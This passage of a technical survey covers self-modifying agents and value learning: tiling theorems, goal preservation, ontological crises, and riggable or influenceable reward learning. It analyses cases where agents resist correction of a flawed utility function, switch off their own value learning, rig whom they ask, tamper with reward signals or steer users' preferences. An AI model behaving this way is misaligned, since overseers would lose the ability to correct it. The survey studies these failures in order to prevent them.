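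Here too, Demski and colleagues criticize their own result. The agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes it makes no coordination mistakes, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". In the proof, the agent never reasons about how its later self will decide.

### Trusting a choice the agent cannot predict

Theorem 3 comes closer to that. Let o be the agent's present observation and o′ a different one on which a modification would change its action. For the stock agent, these might be Monday's and Tuesday's sales reports. Write V(a) for the expected utility of doing a on o, and V(a, b) for the expected utility of doing a on o and b on o′. Both come from the prior. Two descriptions of Tuesday's action are also needed:

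- J is the Tuesday action that belongs to the best pair, meaning the b in the highest V(a, b) where a is an ordinary action.
- K is the Tuesday action that UDT 1.0 selects, meaning the b with the highest E(u | π\*(o′) = b).

The agent can reason about "whatever J turns out to be" without knowing which order that is. V(a, J) is the expected utility of doing a on Monday and then, on Tuesday, doing whatever J turns out to be. V(a, K) is defined the same way. For a self-modifying action m, let m̂ be its ordinary look-alike. The theorem has five assumptions.

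- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each m fixes the action on exactly one other observation, and the action it fixes, bₘ, is an ordinary one.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** V(m) = V(m̂, bₘ). Fixing Tuesday's order is worth the same as doing the look-alike and placing that order anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** max V(a, J) ≥ max V(a, b). The agent expects to do at least as well with "whatever J turns out to be" as with the best pair of specific actions.
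- **Action Coordination.** P(J = K) = 1. The agent is certain that choosing Tuesday's action on its own gives the same answer as choosing the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** P(π\*(o′) = K) = 1. The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 on Tuesday, though it may not know what it will do.

In the proof, a ranges over ordinary actions and b over everything the agent could do on Tuesday.

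1. V(m) = V(m̂, bₘ), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. V(m̂, bₘ) ≤ max V(a, bₘ), because m̂ is one of the ordinary actions.
3. max V(a, bₘ) ≤ max V(a, b), because bₘ is one of the possible Tuesday actions.
4. max V(a, b) ≤ max V(a, J), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. max V(a, J) = max V(a, K), by Action Coordination.
6. max V(a, K) = max V(a), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent is already certain that it will do K, so assuming it adds nothing.

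So V(m) ≤ max V(a), and no self-modifying action is better than the best ordinary one.

Suppose the stock agent can place a small or a large order each day, with these expected profits for the two days together.

| | Small order on Tuesday | Large order on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| **Small order on Monday** | $400 | $700 |
| **Large order on Monday** | $600 | $500 |

The best pair is a small order followed by a large one, so J is "large". If the agent's prior probability of a small order on Monday is 80 per cent, a large order on Tuesday is worth 0.8 × 700 + 0.2 × 500 = $660 and a small one 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 600 = $440, so K is also "large". On Monday, a small order is worth $700 if the agent also fixes Tuesday's order as large. It is worth the same if the agent knows that it will choose the large order anyway, so fixing Tuesday's order gains nothing.

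If the agent is only 90 per cent sure that its calculation will come out as "large", leaving Tuesday's order open is worth 0.9 × 700 + 0.1 × 400 = $670, so the agent would gain $30 by fixing it. Faith in Joint Argmax fails here because the agent values "whatever J turns out to be" at $30 less than the best specific pair.

Uncertainty about J doesn't always do this. If the two Tuesday orders look equally good now, but the agent expects to identify the better one by calculation, leaving the choice open may be worth more than fixing either, which is the usual reason for trusting a smarter successor.

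An earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues keep in an appendix, assumes that learning one of the agent's actions never changes which other action is best. The stock agent violates this assumption because a large order is best on Tuesday after a small one on Monday, and a small order is best after a large one. The newer condition, Action Coordination, allows the best action to depend on another in this way, which helps explain why they prefer it.

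### What the theorem asks of the agent

Demski and colleagues consider Faith in Joint Argmax a rather strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent needn't predict its action, but it must estimate the action's value to be at least as high as if it could. They say this almost violates the Vingean principle, and the $30 in the example shows how little uncertainty it takes to break the assumption. An agent can also satisfy the assumption by overestimating its later choices, so satisfying it does not guarantee that the agent's trust is deserved.

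Another weakness is that the agent has expectations about J and K, which are themselves defined by its own expectations. Christiano's self-describing probabilities would make this rigorous, but they are uncomputable.

The theorem's limits on self-modification are also severe. A new forecaster would change the stock agent's orders on every later day, so the theorem does not cover the decision whether to install one. Demski and colleagues think they can relax these limits considerably, but expect some to remain for agents that learn, because an agent that changes itself permanently never reaches a day when it has seen all the consequences. The theorem also assumes that every modification works exactly as intended.

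Demski's second paper on tiling, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops that last assumption. He explains in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) that the first paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class, with known and certain effects, while in the second every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He calls this an incremental improvement. In his notes on writing the paper (2025), Demski traces it to Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that different instances of a UDT agent might communicate. Communication could help with the buttons. If the agent could leave itself a note saying "I pressed green", it would press green on its second turn, and knowing this, it would press green on its first.

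### Tiling for agents that learn

An older tiling result covers logical inductors, which don't need to be certain about their own calculations. Each day the agent uses the inductor's expected values to choose between two actions, and a known formula assigns a utility to the infinite sequence of actions. The main condition is that the value the agent expects from acting as it normally does that day approaches the value it expects from the specific action it takes. This must also hold in imagined histories where some other procedure chose the last few actions. Under these conditions, the agent eventually sees no gain in letting any other efficiently computable procedure choose its next few actions. Gains are measured relative to how much a day's choice can still affect the total utility, since otherwise they would all shrink to zero over time.

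The condition fails if the environment predicts the agent's action and rewards only the opposite one. The agent may then value each specific action at ½ and "whatever I do" at 0, and it would do better to switch to a procedure that the environment isn't predicting. This problem is easier to dismiss than the others because the environment is unfair, in roughly the sense of Demski and colleagues.

- The proof has to list the rival's actions in advance. The rival could be a fixed timetable of orders, but not a successor that is as capable as the agent, or even one that reacts to what it sees.
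- The utility formula depends only on the agent's actions, so it cannot represent someone who predicts them. This leaves out counterfactual mugging, where the motive to rewrite was clearest.
- An agent gets little evidence about actions it never takes, and a rewrite is usually something it has never tried.
- The result covers a fixed number of days. To trust itself for longer and longer periods, the agent would need more and more of its estimates to be accurate at the same time. Small doubts about each day can add up to a serious doubt about a long plan.

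*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* looks for necessary conditions for tiling in fully general environments. A logical inductor meets only some of these conditions, and only in the limit.

An unsigned note from 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, returns to Theorem 3 and asks what happens when the agent's estimates are slightly wrong. It replaces Faith in Joint Argmax with a version that allows a shortfall ε:

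max V(a, J) ≥ max V(a, b) − ε.

The proof uses this assumption only once, in line 4, so the error passes straight to the conclusion without growing:

V(m) ≤ max V(a) + ε.

The stock agent's shortfall was $30, which was also the most it could gain by fixing Tuesday's order. Errors in the other steps add to the total in the same way.

In the note's next setting, the agent repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns from the rewards. The note uses a model of bounded rationality by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, in which an agent tests hypotheses that each recommend an action and predict its reward. In this setting the average shortfall goes to zero. The agent's beliefs need to be accurate only about the rewards and comparisons it uses to choose.

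The average shortfall can tend to zero even if the agent never runs out of days on which it would gain by rewriting itself. Suppose the shortfall is $30 on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and zero otherwise. Over the first 10,000 days it averages 30 cents a day, and the average keeps falling toward zero, but there is always another day on which the agent would gain $30 by rewriting itself. This matters a good deal for tiling, because an agent that removes a safeguard on one of those days may never put it back.

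The note's result still depends on branch independence, the assumption that learning what the agent does in one situation doesn't change the probabilities of what it does in another. Without it, the agent can rate a better action below a worse one. Suppose action X yields 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does elsewhere, and action Y yields 0.8 or 0.1. X is better in both cases, but if the agent believes that choosing X goes with the bad case and choosing Y with the good one, it values X at 0.2 and Y at 0.8.

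The note offers two ways to do without branch independence. The agent can restrict itself to situations in which its actual choice would be best whatever it does elsewhere, but this gives up the guarantee of the best overall result. Alternatively, it can commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions repeatedly but less and less often. It then learns what each combination is worth, and tiling follows. It doesn't have to try any permanent rewrites, because by Fine-Grained Fairness it can try the look-alike and then place the order that the rewrite would have fixed.

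The average rewards do not show the losses caused by exploration. If the stock agent's options include an order for 900 crates, the agent has to keep placing such orders occasionally, for ever. The note assumes that each combination has a stable average reward, which would be false if an order put the shops out of business. It also keeps Limited Self-Modification. A successor with its own inductor would have a separate set of prices, and the note leaves open how the parent should compare those prices with its own.

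### A prior worth committing to

Learning causes a deeper problem for updateless decision theory (UDT), which judges everything by the agent's prior. That is reasonable if the prior is good. But a logical inductor's early prices are unreliable, and an agent that kept to the commitments it would have made based on them would act almost arbitrarily.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* tests UDT's reliance on a prior with a variant of counterfactual mugging. A week after the agent pays, Omega returns, says it is using the same coin toss, and asks for money again. The prior still gives heads and tails equal chances, so the calculation hasn't changed and UDT pays again. If Omega comes every week for a year, the agent pays $520 because of a possibility it has known to be false since the first visit.

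Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it learns, and they use another variant to show that UDT often does. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration tosses first. Suppose Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses. If the chance of heads is h, paying costs 10h on average and brings in 100(1 − h), so UDT pays only when h is below 10/11. The agent estimates h with the λ = 2 method from Lewis's example, so after nine heads in nine tosses its estimate is exactly 10/11. After ten heads in ten tosses, the estimate is 11/12 and UDT refuses. Here UDT acts as if it had updated on the demonstration.

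In another version of the game, Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over every demonstration it might have seen. Refusing after ten heads would then also lower the chance of receiving the $100 in cases where the demonstration went differently, so UDT pays no matter which demonstration it saw.

A UDT agent generally acts on new information in the usual way, unless it thinks its choice affects what happens in the cases the information rules out. If an agent that learns by thinking could follow the same rule, a bad prior would do much less damage, because the agent would use its better later beliefs except where it had a definite reason to stand by an earlier commitment.

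Nobody yet knows how to build such an agent from a logical inductor. One difficulty is deciding what counts as an observation when beliefs change through thought alone. Demski and colleagues suggest using the agent's complete list of beliefs, which for a logical inductor are the prices it assigns to sentences. But a sentence stating all of a day's prices is far longer than any sentence the inductor has priced by that day. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for such long sentences that make each change of belief an ordinary update. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with a few more conditions, this will support a version of UDT 1.0 and a more realistic tiling theorem.

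Demski has since given these questions a lower priority. He now studies when one logical inductor should trust another, where both update in the usual way. The first represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the second progress by AI.

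## When does an agent protect its values from its own changes?

The tiling theorems assume that the agent's utility function stays the same. But an agent that can rewrite its code can usually rewrite that function too. If the stock agent struggles to keep the shops supplied, it could replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome, including empty shelves, the top score.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced systems would refuse to change their own goals. An agent has to judge the change by its present goals, and a later self with different goals would do less to achieve them, so the change looks bad. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the same paper, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist's suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. It would then work against everything it had originally wanted.

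Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have the odd goal of storing a utility function different from its current one. An agent short of memory might delete parts of a long utility function that it never expects to use. The third and most realistic exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is that an agent may gain by coming to value retaliation for its own sake and letting others see that it does. For example, the stock agent's threat to cancel its supplier's contract over late deliveries would become credible if the agent really wanted to punish lateness.

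Hibbard argues that these tendencies are better described as actions than as drives. This description fits goal preservation, because whether an agent protects its goals depends on how it calculates the value of its options.

### Three ways to value a change of goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compared three such calculations. In their model, each action both does something in the world and sets the agent's utility function from then on. A utility function gives each day a score between 0 and 1, based on what the agent has done and observed so far. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less.

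Let h be the history so far, and h′ the same history after the agent takes action a and sees the result. The agent now has utility function u and policy π, while u_next and π_next are the ones it will have after a. Q(h, a) is the value of taking a, and V(h, π) is the value of following π from h onwards, which equals Q(h, π(h)). The three definitions are:

- Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_next(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
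- Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π_next)]

The hedonistic agent scores each day with whatever utility function it will have by then. The ignorant and realistic agents use today's function for every later day. The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep following today's policy, even if the action it is considering would replace that policy. The realistic agent predicts what it would do after the change.

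Suppose the stock agent gives each day a score of 1 if the bread shelves are full and 0 if they are empty. An order fills them with probability 0.8, and without an order they stay empty. On Monday the agent places an order, and it can also replace its goal with an easy one under which every day scores 1. An agent with the easy goal has no reason to order anything, so suppose it would order nothing on Tuesday. If we count only these two days and set γ to 1 for simplicity, the options have the following values.

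| | Keep the goal | Adopt the easy goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 |

The hedonistic agent adopts the easy goal. The ignorant agent has no preference, so it might adopt the easy goal by accident, as a robot might damage its own circuits without seeing why that matters. Only the realistic agent foresees that the change would leave Tuesday's shelves empty, so it keeps its goal.

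Everitt and colleagues prove all three results in general. A hedonistic agent does best by always choosing the easy goal, because this yields the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). This holds even if the agent correctly predicts its later behaviour, since it would still score that behaviour with the new function. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to keep receiving its scores. Ring and Orseau had similarly found, in the earlier *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, that a reward-seeking agent in a world that can alter its code comes to resemble one whose only purpose is survival.

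The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent's first policy is optimal by its first utility function. Every policy the agent later adopts is then also optimal by that function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. The proof is by induction over time steps. Suppose the agent has chosen optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would act badly after some observation at the next step. The agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability, so adopting that policy would lower its expected utility now, and an optimal agent therefore doesn't adopt it.

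Hibbard had already shown that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, but that is also true of ignorant agents. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, so it holds however the agent breaks ties. It still allows harmless changes, such as faster code that makes the same choices. A designer could instead penalize self-modification in the utility function, but would find it hard to write a penalty that spared the useful changes. Omohundro also doubts that a penalty would work, because an agent that disliked editing its own code could build a second agent to do the new computations.

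### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers changes to the agent's utility function, but not changes to the information that goes into it. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and can use it to set its own utility to 1 permanently. A realistic agent would leave the bug alone, because its later self would stop trying to win. But if its utility function counts the rewards the chess program sends, the agent may still alter the program to send high rewards for lost games.

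Like the tiling theorems of Demski and colleagues, this theorem in effect assumes a fair environment. That rules out Shulman's exception, in which a supplier can read the stock agent's utility function and so treats the agent differently after a change. With such a supplier, a realistic agent may adopt a new goal precisely because it judges the change by its old goal. It could then cancel a contract at a loss long after the threat to cancel has served its purpose.

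*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) objects to the informal argument on the grounds that an agent does not act irrationally by abandoning a goal, because it pursues the goal until the change and no longer has the goal afterwards. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue and needs two days to do it. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic says Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is choosing something that prevents it.

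The critic seems right if Marian's goal is a blue wall. The paper's defender answered that it is not irrational for her to set herself up to fail at a goal she will have lost by the time she fails. In effect, they disagree about whether having a goal includes caring about times when one no longer has it. The realistic value function assumes that it does, so the theorem holds either way. Omohundro's broader claim is more vulnerable, because he meant it to cover almost any intelligent system. The defender accepted that AI systems might preserve their goals for other reasons, for instance because people build them to care about things roughly as humans do.

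### Small errors in choosing

A real agent will not choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, put imperfect agents into the same model. They call an agent an ε-optimiser if the expected discounted utility of its choice is at most ε below the best available. If a self-modifying agent meets this standard on the first day, its expected loss from day t onwards, compared with going back to its first policy, is at most

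min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The loss here is measured from day t, without discounting it back to day 1. A loss of δ from day t onwards is only γᵗ⁻¹δ when discounted to day 1. That can't exceed ε, so δ is at most ε/γᵗ⁻¹. The other term is the most utility the agent can lose.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the most reward an agent can earn from any day onwards is 10. The bound on its loss starts at 0.1, passes 1 on day 23 and reaches the full 10 on day 45. An agent could actually lose this much if it followed a series of policies, each installing the next, that acted perfectly for 44 days and then earned no further reward. Viewed from day 1, all the days from day 45 onwards are together worth only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, so losing them is within the permitted error. An agent that discounts more heavily can deteriorate faster, and with γ = 0.5 the bound doubles every day.

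The agent has lost less than 0.1, which is acceptable by its own discounted standard. But designers often discount only because planning for the distant future takes too much computing, and they will still care about day 45 when it comes. The example also shows why the tiling result, where an error of ε let an agent gain at most ε by rewriting itself, offers little reassurance. That gain is measured on the day of the decision, and a rewrite that loses almost nothing by that measure may be ruinous later.

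Errors in what the agent knows behave differently. Suppose it optimises perfectly, but its utility function is off by up to ε in its score for each day. It may overrate a bad action by ε and underrate a good one by the same amount, so it can lose 2ε a day, or 2ε/(1 − γ) in total. Suppose instead that its probabilities for the next observation are off by up to ε. Its loss is then at most

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

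With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, these limits are 0.2 and about 1.65 out of a possible 10. The second is already large, but neither grows with time. The agent keeps choosing what looks best given its slightly mistaken knowledge, so it never accepts a rewrite that looks worse.

Tětek and colleagues note that these are worst cases and that an ordinary ε-optimiser need not decline this way. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent. Their reassuring result about knowledge depends on the strong assumption that the error stays below ε in every possible situation. A learned utility function could be accurate to within 0.01 on ordinary trading days but very wrong about a flood, and these bounds would then guarantee little.

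### When the world-model changes

An agent's utility function can stop applying, even if it is unchanged, when the agent adopts a new model of the world. Suppose an agent's goal is to hold a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms in the old sense. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. Omohundro's argument requires the agent to consult its present goals, but they cannot resolve the crisis because they assign no scores to the states of the new model.

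De Blanc's solution is to translate. He looks for a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to. To find φ, he also uses a map ψ in the opposite direction. Let T₀ and T₁ describe how an action changes the state in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ describe what the agent sees in each state. The maps should make the following hold as nearly as possible, for every action:

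- ψT₀φ ≈ T₁. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give the new model's prediction.
- φT₁ψ ≈ T₀. The same should work in the other direction.
- A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ψ ≈ A₀. Corresponding states should look the same to the agent.

He adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, and searches for the maps with the smallest total.

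In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations. A simple search program, run ten times from random starting points, gave the translation below. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing in the second location from the left.

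| New location | Old location | Utility for "right-hand end" | Utility for "second from left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, the middle of the corridor is worth half a point. It is hard to say whether that is correct, because the original goal doesn't determine the answer.

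De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computing for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and movements stay the same. It also matches states only by how they behave and look. Suppose the stock agent's new model distinguishes uncontaminated bread from bread with a contaminant that the agent's sensors can't detect and that changes nothing else in the model. Both would translate to "bread" and get the same utility, even though the difference may be the most important thing the agent has learned.

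One could avoid the crisis by defining utility over the agent's observations, which don't change when its model of physics does. Everitt and colleagues' model defines utility this way. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and any signal the agent receives is only a proxy for it that the agent may learn to manipulate.

### Keeping the wrong goal

Even a perfect translation would preserve a bad utility function as well as a good one. Suppose the stock agent's designers scored revenue and waste but forgot food safety. When they try to add it, a realistic agent will see that its corrected self would sometimes give up revenue. That is a loss under its present utility function, so it has a reason to prevent the correction. Everitt and colleagues list this among the faults of realistic agents, and note that such agents may also stop exploring if exploration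 lowers their expected utility. Stopping exploration would undo the repair in which a tiling agent commits to trying every combination of ordinary actions forever.

An agent built to learn its values still has a reason to protect its current ones if learning means replacing one utility function with another. Suppose the agent values only revenue on Monday and expects customers' complaints to teach it to value freshness by Friday. Friday's agent will order too little by the standard of Monday's utility function, so Monday's agent would do better to switch off its learning. To want to keep learning, it would have to be unsure on Monday what it should value and treat the complaints as evidence about that. Even then, it might find ways to influence the complaints.

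## What goes wrong when an agent can influence what it learns about values?

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, described an agent that does not know which utility function is right and learns about it from experience. A history h is the complete list of the agent's actions and observations, including those still to come. After some events e, the agent takes the action a with the highest value of

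Σₕ P(h | e, a) × Σᵤ P(u | h) u(h).

- P(h | e, a) is the probability of history h, given the events so far and action a.
- P(u | h) is the probability that u is the right utility function, given everything that happens in h.
- u(h) is the score that u gives to h.

The second sum is a history's average score across the candidate utility functions. The first sum averages those scores over the histories that a might lead to. For the stock agent, the candidates might be revenue and freshness, and h would include the customers' complaints. The designers supply P(u | h), which is the agent's rule for learning values.

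Dewey's formula judges each history by what the agent would believe about values at the end of it. *Value learners & wireheading*, a commentary on the model, illustrates why this matters with a drone that delivers a sandwich. The customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and the drone can find out which for a small penalty. If the drone judged by its present values, the two destinations would be equally good and it would gain nothing by checking. It checks because the formula uses the values it will have afterwards, which will clearly favor one destination. The formula therefore avoids the mistake of Monday's stock agent, which wanted to switch off its learning because it judged Friday's orders by Monday's values.

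The commentary also points out that the second sum depends only on h, so one could write it as a single function U(h). The agent is therefore an ordinary maximiser with a fixed utility function, and it has the usual reasons to protect that function. If U is high for histories in which the agent comes to accept an easy goal, the agent will try to bring about those histories. The commentary suggests asking whether the agent would expect to gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites people's brains.

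### Reasons not to ask

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows the flaw with a choice he calls "Cake or Death". A machine can bake one cake or kill three people. It assigns equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can ask its programmer which is right, and the answer will remove its uncertainty.

If the machine doesn't ask, it stays undecided, and killing three people is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5 to it, against ½ for a cake. If it thinks both answers are equally likely, asking has a value of ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 under the formula, so the machine asks.

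Now suppose the machine can predict that the programmer will say "cake". Asking is worth only 1, because the machine would then bake one cake. Not asking is still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask, and it kills three people. Predicting the answer doesn't change its values, because they change only when it hears the answer. If baking cakes had been easier than killing, the machine would have chosen to ask, and would have given up some value to do so.

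Van Fraassen's principle of deferring to one's later beliefs rules this out for matters of fact. Armstrong proposes a similar rule for values, which he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function u and action a,

E[later P(u is right) | a] = present P(u is right).

The machine can still learn under this rule. Asking may move the probability of "cake" from ½ to 0 or 1, as long as the average stays at ½. But a machine that is sure the answer will be "cake" has to value cakes already.

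The rule still allows one kind of evasion. Suppose the machine can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. It expects the programmer to say that the right option is whichever is harder. Cakes and deaths are now symmetrical, so the odds that each is right stay even whatever the machine does, and the rule holds. But asking has an expected value of 1 and not asking has an expected value of 1.5, so the machine again avoids the question. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold conditional on any fact, such as "cakes are easy".

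An agent that can't steer its values has good reason to examine them. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that, under quite general conditions, refining one's values before acting has positive expected utility. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. On reflection, the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can share it and both get what they want. The theorem assumes that the agent does not expect its values to shift in any particular direction, which is much the same as Armstrong's condition.

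### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) turned these examples into a general theory. Its reward functions score whole histories, as Dewey's utility functions do. It defines a learning process as any rule that gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) after a complete history h. This definition covers even an agent that writes down its own reward function and then obeys it.

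A learning process is **uninfluenceable** if the right reward function depends only on which environment μ the agent is in, so that the agent is just finding out a fact about the world. There must be a fixed rule P(R | μ) such that, for every history,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

A process is **riggable** if the agent's choice of policy can change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might end up with. The process is unriggable if every policy gives the same average from every point onwards.

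Their main example is a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever reward function that parent names. Banking is easier to do well in, so the banker's reward function yields 10 and the doctor's yields 1. Whether the child can rig this process depends on what it expects its parents to say.

| What the child expects | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
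| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

When the parents agree, asking either one reveals the same fact. When their answers are independent, the two careers are equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so it can't make either more likely by choosing whom to ask. But no fact settles which career is right before the child asks. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", then banking is right if the child asks her and medicine is right if it asks him. In the riggable case, the child can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask, so it asks its mother and gets 10 instead of 1.

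The child will even pay to do this. Suppose asking the mother costs 1 under both reward functions.

| | Ask the mother, who says "banker" | Ask the father, who says "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| **Banker's reward function** | 9 | 10 |
| **Doctor's reward function** | 0 | 1 |

Asking the mother is worse in both rows. The child still asks her because it scores that choice with the banker's function, which gives 9, and the alternative with the doctor's, which gives 1.

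Armstrong and colleagues prove that if a process is unriggable, the best policy never accepts a certain loss of reward under every candidate reward function. If the process is riggable, the best policy does accept such a loss under some relabelling, which replaces the candidate reward functions with others but keeps the structure of the process. The theorem needs the relabelling because a riggable process may not lead to such a loss with its original reward functions. In the example without the extra cost, the child rigs the answer but loses nothing under either function.

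Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds only in a weaker sense. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour, though this may require a larger set of possible environments. The construction can be very artificial. In the example of the parents with independent answers, if both would answer "banker", it assigns a reward function of 3/2 of the banker's minus 1/2 of the doctor's. This penalises success in medicine, which two votes for banking give no reason to do. If the parents would disagree, it assigns half of each function. After the mother says "banker", these two possibilities are equally likely, and their average is the banker's function, as required.

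An unriggable process can also go badly wrong. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if its opponent wins. "White wins" and "black wins" remain equally likely to be its goal, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The swap changes the odds of each goal given which side the agent plays, which is the same gap that Armstrong found in his own first rule.

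### Fixing the answer in advance

A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing the agent's values on what it would have learned if it had behaved differently. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent told to maximise the reward function written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to a function somebody wrote an hour ago, the agent can't influence it. If it refers to whatever the envelope contains in an hour, the agent can write its own reward function. If it refers to what the envelope *would* have contained had nobody turned the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing in it.

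They tested this on a small grid where money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The counterfactual learner used the answer the mother would have given. They treated that answer as correct and calculated the reward figures from it.

| What the agent expects | Ordinary learner | Its reward | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
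| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Walks to the mother to hear the answer, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the middle row, the ordinary learner values its plan at 4.9, because it remains officially undecided as long as it asks nobody.

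A serious drawback of the method is that the designers have to settle a great deal before the agent runs, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs. If the designers make a mistake, the feature that keeps the agent from tampering with the process also keeps them from repairing it.

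A more recent method lets the agent keep learning but screens the experiences it learns from. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built an agent that judges changes by its current values, as Everitt's realistic agent does. When a reward is unexpected, the agent trains two copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies with its current estimate of reward and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. In one test, diamonds were worth 1 and rocks −1, but a switch made each rock appear to be worth 10. The agent rejected the experiences that would have taught it to collect rocks. Across seven simulated tasks, it did about as well as an agent trained on the true rewards.

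If the agent's estimates of how well each copy would do are within ε of the truth, accepting an experience leaves the agent at most 2ε worse off than ignoring that experience. The bound covers one comparison at a time, so small losses could still add up. The agent also needs some initial data free of misleading rewards. This is a serious limitation for the stock agent whose designers forgot food safety, because its estimates would be wrong from the start and it might discard the complaints that could correct them.

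### People who change

Both methods rely on a standard from an early stage, and people may change after that. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. Under Bob's original preferences, the first exposure is worth −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has more than two steps in which to act.

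A system that serves only Bob's initial preferences won't try to change them. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using it, the system will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also note that the same numbers could describe influence that seems welcome, such as helping Bob learn to enjoy exercise. So the mathematics alone can't determine which of Bob's preferences the system should serve.

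Some recent theory avoids this problem by assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets a person's preferences change from round to round, but nature fixes the whole sequence before play, so the assistant cannot affect it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead models a generator whose outputs shape its users' preferences, which then determine which outputs it retrains on.

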